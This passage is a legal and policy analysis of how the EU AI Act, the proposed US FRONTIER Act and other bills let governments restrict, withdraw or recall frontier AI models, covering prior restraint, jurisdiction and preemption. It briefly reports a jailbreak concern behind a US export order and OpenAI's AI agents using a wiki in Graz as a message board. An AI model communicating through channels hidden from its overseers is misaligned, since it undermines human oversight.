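The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known more than they shared. Without a published finding, outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

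The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives both dates). Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" could mean a better filter or almost anything else the government wanted.

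Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The EU already has a written procedure for this, and several members of Congress have proposed one.

### Article 93 of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission demand that a developer comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and training-data summaries. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A restriction might keep one feature out of the EU. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also takes the model away from customers who already have it. For a closed model on the developer's own machines, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same.

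The Commission can require risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU, but the text requires only that withdrawal be necessary and appropriate. A developer would argue that the harsher measure can't need less evidence. The EU's principle of proportionality supports that argument, because the Commission must choose the least burdensome measure that would work. Ordering a withdrawal without an evaluation would therefore be risky for the Commission unless the danger was urgent.

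The Commission can begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the developer promises to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, expects such a dialogue to come before most orders. Both sides have reason to prefer a dialogue, because the developer keeps its model on sale and the Commission gets an enforceable promise without having to defend an order in court.

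Before imposing a measure, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. It must also state the exact grounds for the measure. Both duties come from the EU's product-safety rules, which apply here through Article 94. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. The order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer must show an arguable case and a threat of serious, irreparable harm. Lost sales usually don't count as irreparable, because money can make up for them later. A developer that ignores an Article 93 demand risks a fine under the Act, which the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase.

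The Commission first publicly linked the recall power to particular incidents on 11 September, six days after OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Asked about the agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. He would not say when the Commission had received OpenAI's incident report, so the public couldn't tell whether OpenAI had reported promptly.

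The Commission has since sent more questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Article 93 order was public by early December. The power may still have had some effect, since a developer has more reason to answer properly when the Commission could take its model off the market.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The provisions described here come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives) and may change.

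Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. A model on sale today could therefore meet this definition even if the disaster it might cause is years away. A court might require the disaster itself to be close, but Congress could settle the question by writing that requirement into the bill.

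The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the section doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so an official who wants more discretion could choose not to. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticises all the current proposals for assuming that somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe.

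In an emergency, the process would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.

At the hearing, the government bears a light burden of proof. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase that in federal contracting means enough information for a reasonable belief. The Secretary can also appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order reviews it.

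A final order requires the full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time, based on the facts at that point. This protects against an order staying in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The Secretary must also lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it.

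Ordinary court review begins only after the final order and takes place in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can set the order aside if the developer shows that it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Suing doesn't suspend the order. The penalty is up to $10 million per violation per day, so a company that defied a 90-day order could owe up to $900 million for a single continuing violation. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

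The power also allows for corrections, despite the section's title. An order can apply only to certain users or uses, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could forbid a developer to let its model answer virology questions from unvetted users until the developer installs a working filter, without restricting other users.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June order, which it seems meant to address, because the Commerce Department cited national security. A future Secretary could describe a worry about foreign hackers as less than catastrophic and send another private letter.

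### The other proposals

None of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | House bill, July 2026; updated text to follow |
| Representative Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill | Order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies | House bill, July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Block the release of certain models it judges unsafe | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no public text then |
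| SAFE AI Act | Stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Outline only, November 2026 |

Lieu's bill would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The Senate draft could go furthest. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could stop a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, including Senate majority leader John Thune, had not settled how much power officials would have. The power would amount to licensing if developers needed approval before launching, but would be closer to an emergency order if they could launch unless officials objected. Gold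 (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

Six days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for binding government standards. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition also called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. Such standards would make a blocking power easier to defend, because an official could point to a test the model had failed and a judge could check the result.

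Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority". The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. The announcement doesn't give details that would affect how well the authority works, such as the required evidence and the time limits.

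### Is stopping a model a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before it reaches its audience. American courts distrust such orders more than punishment afterwards, because they keep the public from judging the speech for itself. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the state close a newspaper as a public nuisance. If a chatbot's answers count as speech, a developer could argue that an order suspending the model stops millions of lawful conversations to prevent a few harmful ones. If a court accepted that argument, the government would have to prove that leaving the model in service would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

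The government replies that it is stopping a product or conduct, and that any loss of speech is incidental. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, although it probably does protect text people create with the model. The Supreme Court supported a similar distinction in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), which concerned New York's closure of an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The owner could sell the same books elsewhere, and the illegal conduct had nothing to do with them.

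That case fits an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers, since hacking is conduct no matter who or what does it. The case fits much less well if the danger is that the model explains how to make a weapon, because the government is then responding to what the model tells people.

Even there, precedent doesn't rule out an order. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. That precedent would be hard to extend to a model that only gives bad medical advice or offends politicians.

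Mark and Scher expect courts to treat limits on access to a model as, at most, an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if it follows the right procedure. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a board whose approval cinemas needed before showing a film. The Court required the board to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to prove its case there.

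The FRONTIER Act would have trouble meeting that standard. A developer might have to wait up to 45 days before making an ordinary court challenge, and would then have to bring the case itself. The bill allows earlier claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether this covers a claim that a particular order violates free speech. Congress could remove much of the doubt by letting a judge review provisional orders within days. This would reduce safety only slightly, since the order could stay in force during the review.

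The outcome would depend on a few facts about the case:

- whether the danger comes from the model's actions or from information in its answers
- whether a filter or a limit on some users would remove it
- how soon the harm could happen, and how good the evidence is
- whether users could get the same help from another model

The last point was Anthropic's main complaint about the June order. If rival models can find the same software flaws, suspending one model restricts a lot of speech while preventing little harm.

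### What withdrawal can still achieve

Anthropic's compliance in June shows that a developer can switch off a closed model quickly. But this can do users a lot of harm, because some will have built the model into hospital software or customer services. Access to an older model can reduce that harm. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout.

A narrow order may also affect people it doesn't cover. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. An official who wants to restrict only some users therefore has to know whether the developer can distinguish them from the rest.

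Withdrawal achieves much less once someone has copied the weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. In *The Progressive* case, the government similarly dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information. A withdrawal order might still keep the model from ordinary users and stop the developer from improving it, but finding the copies and strengthening whatever the model could attack would be more urgent.

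Other companies may have trained models on the withdrawn model's answers. The FRONTIER Act therefore extends an order to modified versions and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A rival that had collected millions of answers on its own could keep using a model trained on them.

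The two systems differ most clearly on internal use. A developer could take a dangerous model off the market and keep using it to write code or train a successor. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop that too. The Commission might be able to restrict internal use of a model already on sale by demanding that the developer reduce its risks, but the AI Act's exemption for research and testing probably puts purely internal models outside its power.

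### From the first warning to the lifted order

Suppose a very large developer sells a closed model in Europe and the United States. On day 0, experts discover that users can get detailed help growing a dangerous virus by disguising their requests. In the US column of the table, the experts work for the independent verification body that the FRONTIER Act would require, and in the EU column they sit on the AI Act's scientific panel.

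| Day | EU procedure | Proposed US procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The panel warns the Commission | The verification body concludes that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | The Commission demands test records | Deadline for referring the risk to the Secretary of Commerce |
| 5 | The Commission urgently restricts the model without a prior hearing | The Secretary issues a provisional order without notice |
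| 10 | The developer gives its side, and the Commission reviews the measure | The developer requests a hearing |
| 20 | The developer adds a filter, but testers get round it | Same |
| 40 | No fixed deadline | Deadline for the decision after the hearing |
| 42 | The restriction continues | The Secretary issues a final order, valid until day 132 |
| 60 | The developer shows that a second filter works | The developer shows the same and asks the Secretary to lift the order |
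| 74 | No fixed deadline for an answer | Deadline for an answer |

If the second filter removes the danger, the Secretary must lift the American order. The Commission would also have to justify continuing its restriction, but Article 93 sets no expiry date, so the developer might have to go back to court if officials were slow. However, the developer could have asked the EU court for help from day 5, while in Washington it would ordinarily have had to wait until day 42.

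If the danger had seemed less urgent, the Commission could have evaluated the model, given the developer its ten working days, and perhaps accepted a binding promise to install the filter, all while the model stayed on the market. This slower route suits a safeguard that needs improvement, but it would be a poor choice here because anyone who got the instructions during the negotiations would still have them after the developer installed the filter.

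## Which government can bind a developer

A government can enforce an order to withdraw a model only against a company within its reach. A developer may train a model in one state, have its head office in another and sell access in a hundred countries. Each law therefore specifies the connection that makes a developer subject to it.

### What connects a developer to a law

California's training-data law, AB 2013, applies when Californians can use the system. The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation it used in training, with no location requirement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the federal FRONTIER Act would cover "any entity operating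 in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started training a frontier model.

These choices matter most in three situations. The table shows whether each law would apply.

| Law | Foreign developer with no local office | Model used only inside the company | Model withheld from that market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Yes, if Californians can use the system | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes on paper | Yes | Yes, if the developer has other ties to California |
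| RAISE Act | Yes, if the model is deployed or operating in New York | Only if developed or operating there | Only if developed or operating there |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if it does business with the US | Yes | Yes, if it does other business with the US |
| EU AI Act | Yes, and it must appoint a representative | Mostly no | No |
| China's interim measures | Yes, if it serves the public in mainland China | No | No |

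A law can easily cover foreign developers, but it is hard to enforce against them. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing the data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Governments can often act through app stores and cloud companies, which have local offices even when the developer has none. Fines are harder to collect. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company without an EU office, and have struggled to make it pay.

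The AI Act tries to reduce this problem by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. The representative keeps the technical documents, responds to the AI Office and must resign if the developer breaks the rules. This gives officials a contact in the EU, but the representative probably couldn't pay a large fine.

A model used only inside the company falls outside any law that depends on a sale. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a developer that used an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot does not qualify for this exclusion, although a preamble guides courts and does not bind them. SB 53 deals with internal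 use more directly, because its duties begin with training and the safety plans it requires must cover risks inside the company.

A developer can avoid California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act by withholding its model from those markets. A San Francisco company that did so would still be subject to SB 53, which applies whether or not the model has users in California. But if a company had no staff, customers or computers in California, the state's courts could hear a case against it only if it had deliberately done business there.

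### Can California regulate training in Tennessee?

xAI trains its models in Memphis, Tennessee. Suppose California banned the sale of any model trained on detailed virology data. To keep its Californian customers, xAI would have to change what it does in Memphis.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that this also limits what states can do, even where Congress has not acted. This limit is known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally may not favour its own businesses over those from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

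The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. Farming groups argued that a state may almost never pass a law that in practice controls commerce outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that rule, because nearly every state law has effects elsewhere.

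According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh burdens against benefits. California still won because only four justices held both views.

After *Ross*, xAI could not defeat the virology law just by showing that it changes conduct in Tennessee. xAI would do better to argue about cost. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned, for four justices, that pork producers could change their farms, keep separate animals for California or leave the Californian market. Developers have the same choices, but a separate frontier model costs far more than a separate herd. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* similarly distinguishes AI from pork, noting that the farmers had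 many ways to adapt.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* takes the opposite view. In early internet cases, courts struck down state laws because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Companies now can, and they already adjust their products by location. This reasoning works well for a crisis notice or a filter, which a developer can switch on for Californians alone. It is much weaker for training requirements, because once a model is finished, nobody can cheaply produce a version for California that never learned virology. California could avoid most of this difficulty by accepting a filter instead of requiring a change in training.

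xAI would also need a court willing to compare its costs with the law's benefits. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought that was impossible in *Ross*, because money and animal welfare have no common measure. Deaths in an epidemic are somewhat easier to set against money, so a court might be readier to do the comparison here. But it might then find that the benefits were enormous.

The wording of the law also matters, because a ban on selling such a model in California resembles the pork law, while a ban on training one anywhere would directly regulate conduct in Tennessee. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales made outside Minnesota. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), an industry memo, emphasizes that ruling but accepts that the law is less clear for rules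 that are neither price controls nor ordinary conditions of sale. Because SB 53 doesn't specify where it applies, California could run into legal trouble if it ever enforced the law against a company with hardly any connection to the state.

California's position would be weakest if another state required what California prohibited, a situation *Ross* left open. It is strongest for disclosure, because a developer can satisfy several states with one document. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) criticized the debate over state AI laws for mostly ignoring the limits on a state's power beyond its borders. xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act under the dormant Commerce Clause in April 2026, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on that claim.

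### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Congress can settle these disputes by passing a statute, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption. Congress can name the state laws it wants to displace. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law would obstruct the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules.

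In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order, without a statute. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* dates the task force's launch to 9 January 2026. The task force can sue on the grounds that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with federal law, or on any other ground the attorney general considers appropriate. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March, and agencies to explore withholding grants from states that have them.

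An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law, because the president carries out federal law and does not make it. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure. Grants have a similar limit, because Congress must authorise any condition attached to them, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

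The task force can still win cases. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must refer a state law to it, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must grant an injunction. Developers must obey the law until then. But the threat of lawsuits or lost grants may discourage a legislature that has little money to defend its laws.

The order's early results were modest. Colorado's AI Act was the only state law it named, as Axios reported, and the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against that law. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states, and that the Commerce Department had still not published its list. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating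 AI anyway. In November, New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The Justice Department formed another AI task force the same month, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, says its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, which is different from challenging state laws.

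### Three versions of federal preemption

Congress, unlike the president, has the power to override state AI laws, but it has not agreed on how to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have since proposed narrower versions.

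| Version | State laws it would displace | AB 2013 | State laws on safety plans | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Those "specifically regulating" model development | Displaced | Displaced | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Probably kept | Largely displaced | None |
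| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Would spare laws stronger than the federal one | Probably kept | Kept where stronger | Full text to follow |

The June draft reached further than its wording might suggest. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that the draft's definition of development covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough. He expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. A federal law already governed slaughterhouses and barred states from adding rules, so the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it was really a command to slaughterhouses. The Court upheld another California ban on pork sales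 in *Ross*, where Congress had not legislated.

On Bullock's reading, the draft could preempt a state law protecting children from chatbots if companies had to retrain their models to comply. The draft exempts activities after deployment, but many laws do not distinguish between activities before and after deployment. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace AB 2013 and part of California's watermarking law, and said it would "federalize" the state laws on frontier safety (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Developers would have followed federal rules instead, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce them.

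The July bill answers much of this criticism. It preserves general laws, protections for minors, and rules on how people deploy and use AI. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects that preemption would start at once and never expire, while the federal market for auditors would take years to develop. If the bill displaced Illinois's audit requirement before federal auditors were ready, the largest developers could go without state or federal audits in the meantime. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until federal audits begin.

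The November revision would make the federal law a minimum standard rather than a maximum. Deadlines would be easy to compare. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than the 15 days in the June draft. It is harder to say whether a yearly state audit is stronger than a different kind of federal supervision, and companies would litigate that question unless Congress defined "stronger".

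None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The July bill was still in committee, and bills that Congress does not pass before the new session in January 2027 lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control. That probably helps the November approach, although Trahan is a Democrat and faced opposition from her own side over preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that Massachusetts groups, including Common Cause and the Disability Law Center, had urged her to reconsider.

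### One national rule or many state ones

The best argument for a national rule is that the federal government can regulate developers better than the states can. Bullock makes this case strongly, despite having opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause. Illinois's audit law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for audits and safety plans and work with national security agencies. That advantage depends on officials wanting to use their powers, and Bullock doubts that the current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, does.

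Business groups worry more about cost. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that start-ups cannot easily keep their products out of individual states or pass compliance costs on to customers. It wants states to regulate harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination within their borders. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, also promotes a single national framework. The cost argument is fairly weak for safety plans, because the three state laws are near copies of one another and put their main duties on large companies. It would be much stronger if fifty states each regulated training data.

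Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has enacted very little, so preempting the states could leave no government regulating developers. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". State lawmakers had similar fears, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal safety standards that would preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026)). Bullock worries mainly about laws that states have not yet written. A three-year freeze would have stopped states from responding to whatever models can do in 2028.

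The common defense of state laws as experiments is weaker for AI than for, say, schools. If a handful of developers adopt California's rule nationwide, no unaffected state remains for comparison. States can still learn which reports officials find useful and which definitions companies exploit.

States would also keep considerable power, because all three federal versions preserve general laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that on 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts under ordinary rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, a claim that requires no AI statute.

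### How the EU reaches American training

Like California in the pork case, the EU can set conditions for selling in its market, which has about 450 million people, even though it has no authority over a data centre in Tennessee. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that companies can't gain an advantage by training under looser rules.

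A developer could object that copyright is territorial, so American law decides whether copying in Tennessee was legal. The Commission could reply that the Act regulates the sale in Europe, not the copying. That reply supports a duty to have a policy and explain it. It is less certain that the policy must treat all copying in America as though it happened in Europe, because that broader requirement depends heavily on the preamble.

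The 2026 amendments known as the AI Omnibus kept the main duties on general-purpose models. Companies gained most from delays to other parts of the Act, especially the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more responsibility for products that a developer builds on its own model, so a company like OpenAI will deal more with one European regulator and less with 27 national ones.

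The US government objects to this kind of reach. Vice-President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies, including the French developer Mistral, though the dispute was mainly over Europe's rules and taxes for online platforms. Tariffs could hurt Europe far more than any fine would hurt OpenAI, so US threats may make the Commission cautious about using its harshest powers. The Commission still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in August.

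### When companies stay away

A developer can respond to a strict rule by leaving the market or never entering it. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while it dealt with the Irish privacy regulator's concerns. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its main AI features from Europe because of EU competition law, and it released most of them there the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-handling models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

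These companies mostly cited privacy and competition law to explain the delays, so the cases are not good evidence about the AI Act. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators for delays that may have had other causes. Still, Europeans went without the products for months.

Most of the products eventually arrived, which suggests that the market is usually worth the effort of complying. For example, OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT in March 2023 after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing their data. It restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. A regulator has this leverage only if complying costs the company less than losing the sales. Italy asked for notices and forms. If it had demanded that OpenAI retrain its model without any Italian's personal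 data, the company might have stayed away.

A developer's threat to leave is also less credible in a big market than in a small one. A developer would lose little by leaving a state of a million people, so a small state has more reason to copy California's rules than to write its own.

### Does the strictest rule become the global one?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through companies' own choices. The effect is most likely when a company cannot cheaply make a separate version of its product for Europe. Whether a language model developer can do so depends on what the rule regulates. A ban on certain training data would probably affect every customer, because developers train a large model once and sell it everywhere, but they can easily limit a notice or filter to one region.

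Companies sometimes make one version even when they could make two, as Anthropic did with its watermarks, presumably because this is simpler than tracking where each text will end up.

Disclosure has spread much less. OpenAI's training-data summary for the EU is far more detailed than its page for California. The company did not improve the California page to match, and California's vaguer law gave it little reason to. But the EU summary is online, so Californians still benefit from the European rule.

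This could matter in xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013. xAI argues that the law would destroy its trade secrets, but it has already published a European summary for Grok. Anything in that summary is no longer secret, so xAI can make its claim only for details that California requires and Europe does not. xAI could fairly answer that the EU form lets it withhold more, such as the names of private datasets that the public does not know about.

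Bullock describes the safety plan xAI published under SB 53 as bare and general, and sees no realistic way for California to demand more. xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which sets a stricter standard. That standard may well improve xAI's internal practices, but the public cannot easily tell, because most of the additional detail goes to the regulator in confidence.

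Some strict rules are unlikely to spread. A chatbot that met China's requirements on political answers, for example, would put off most customers elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.
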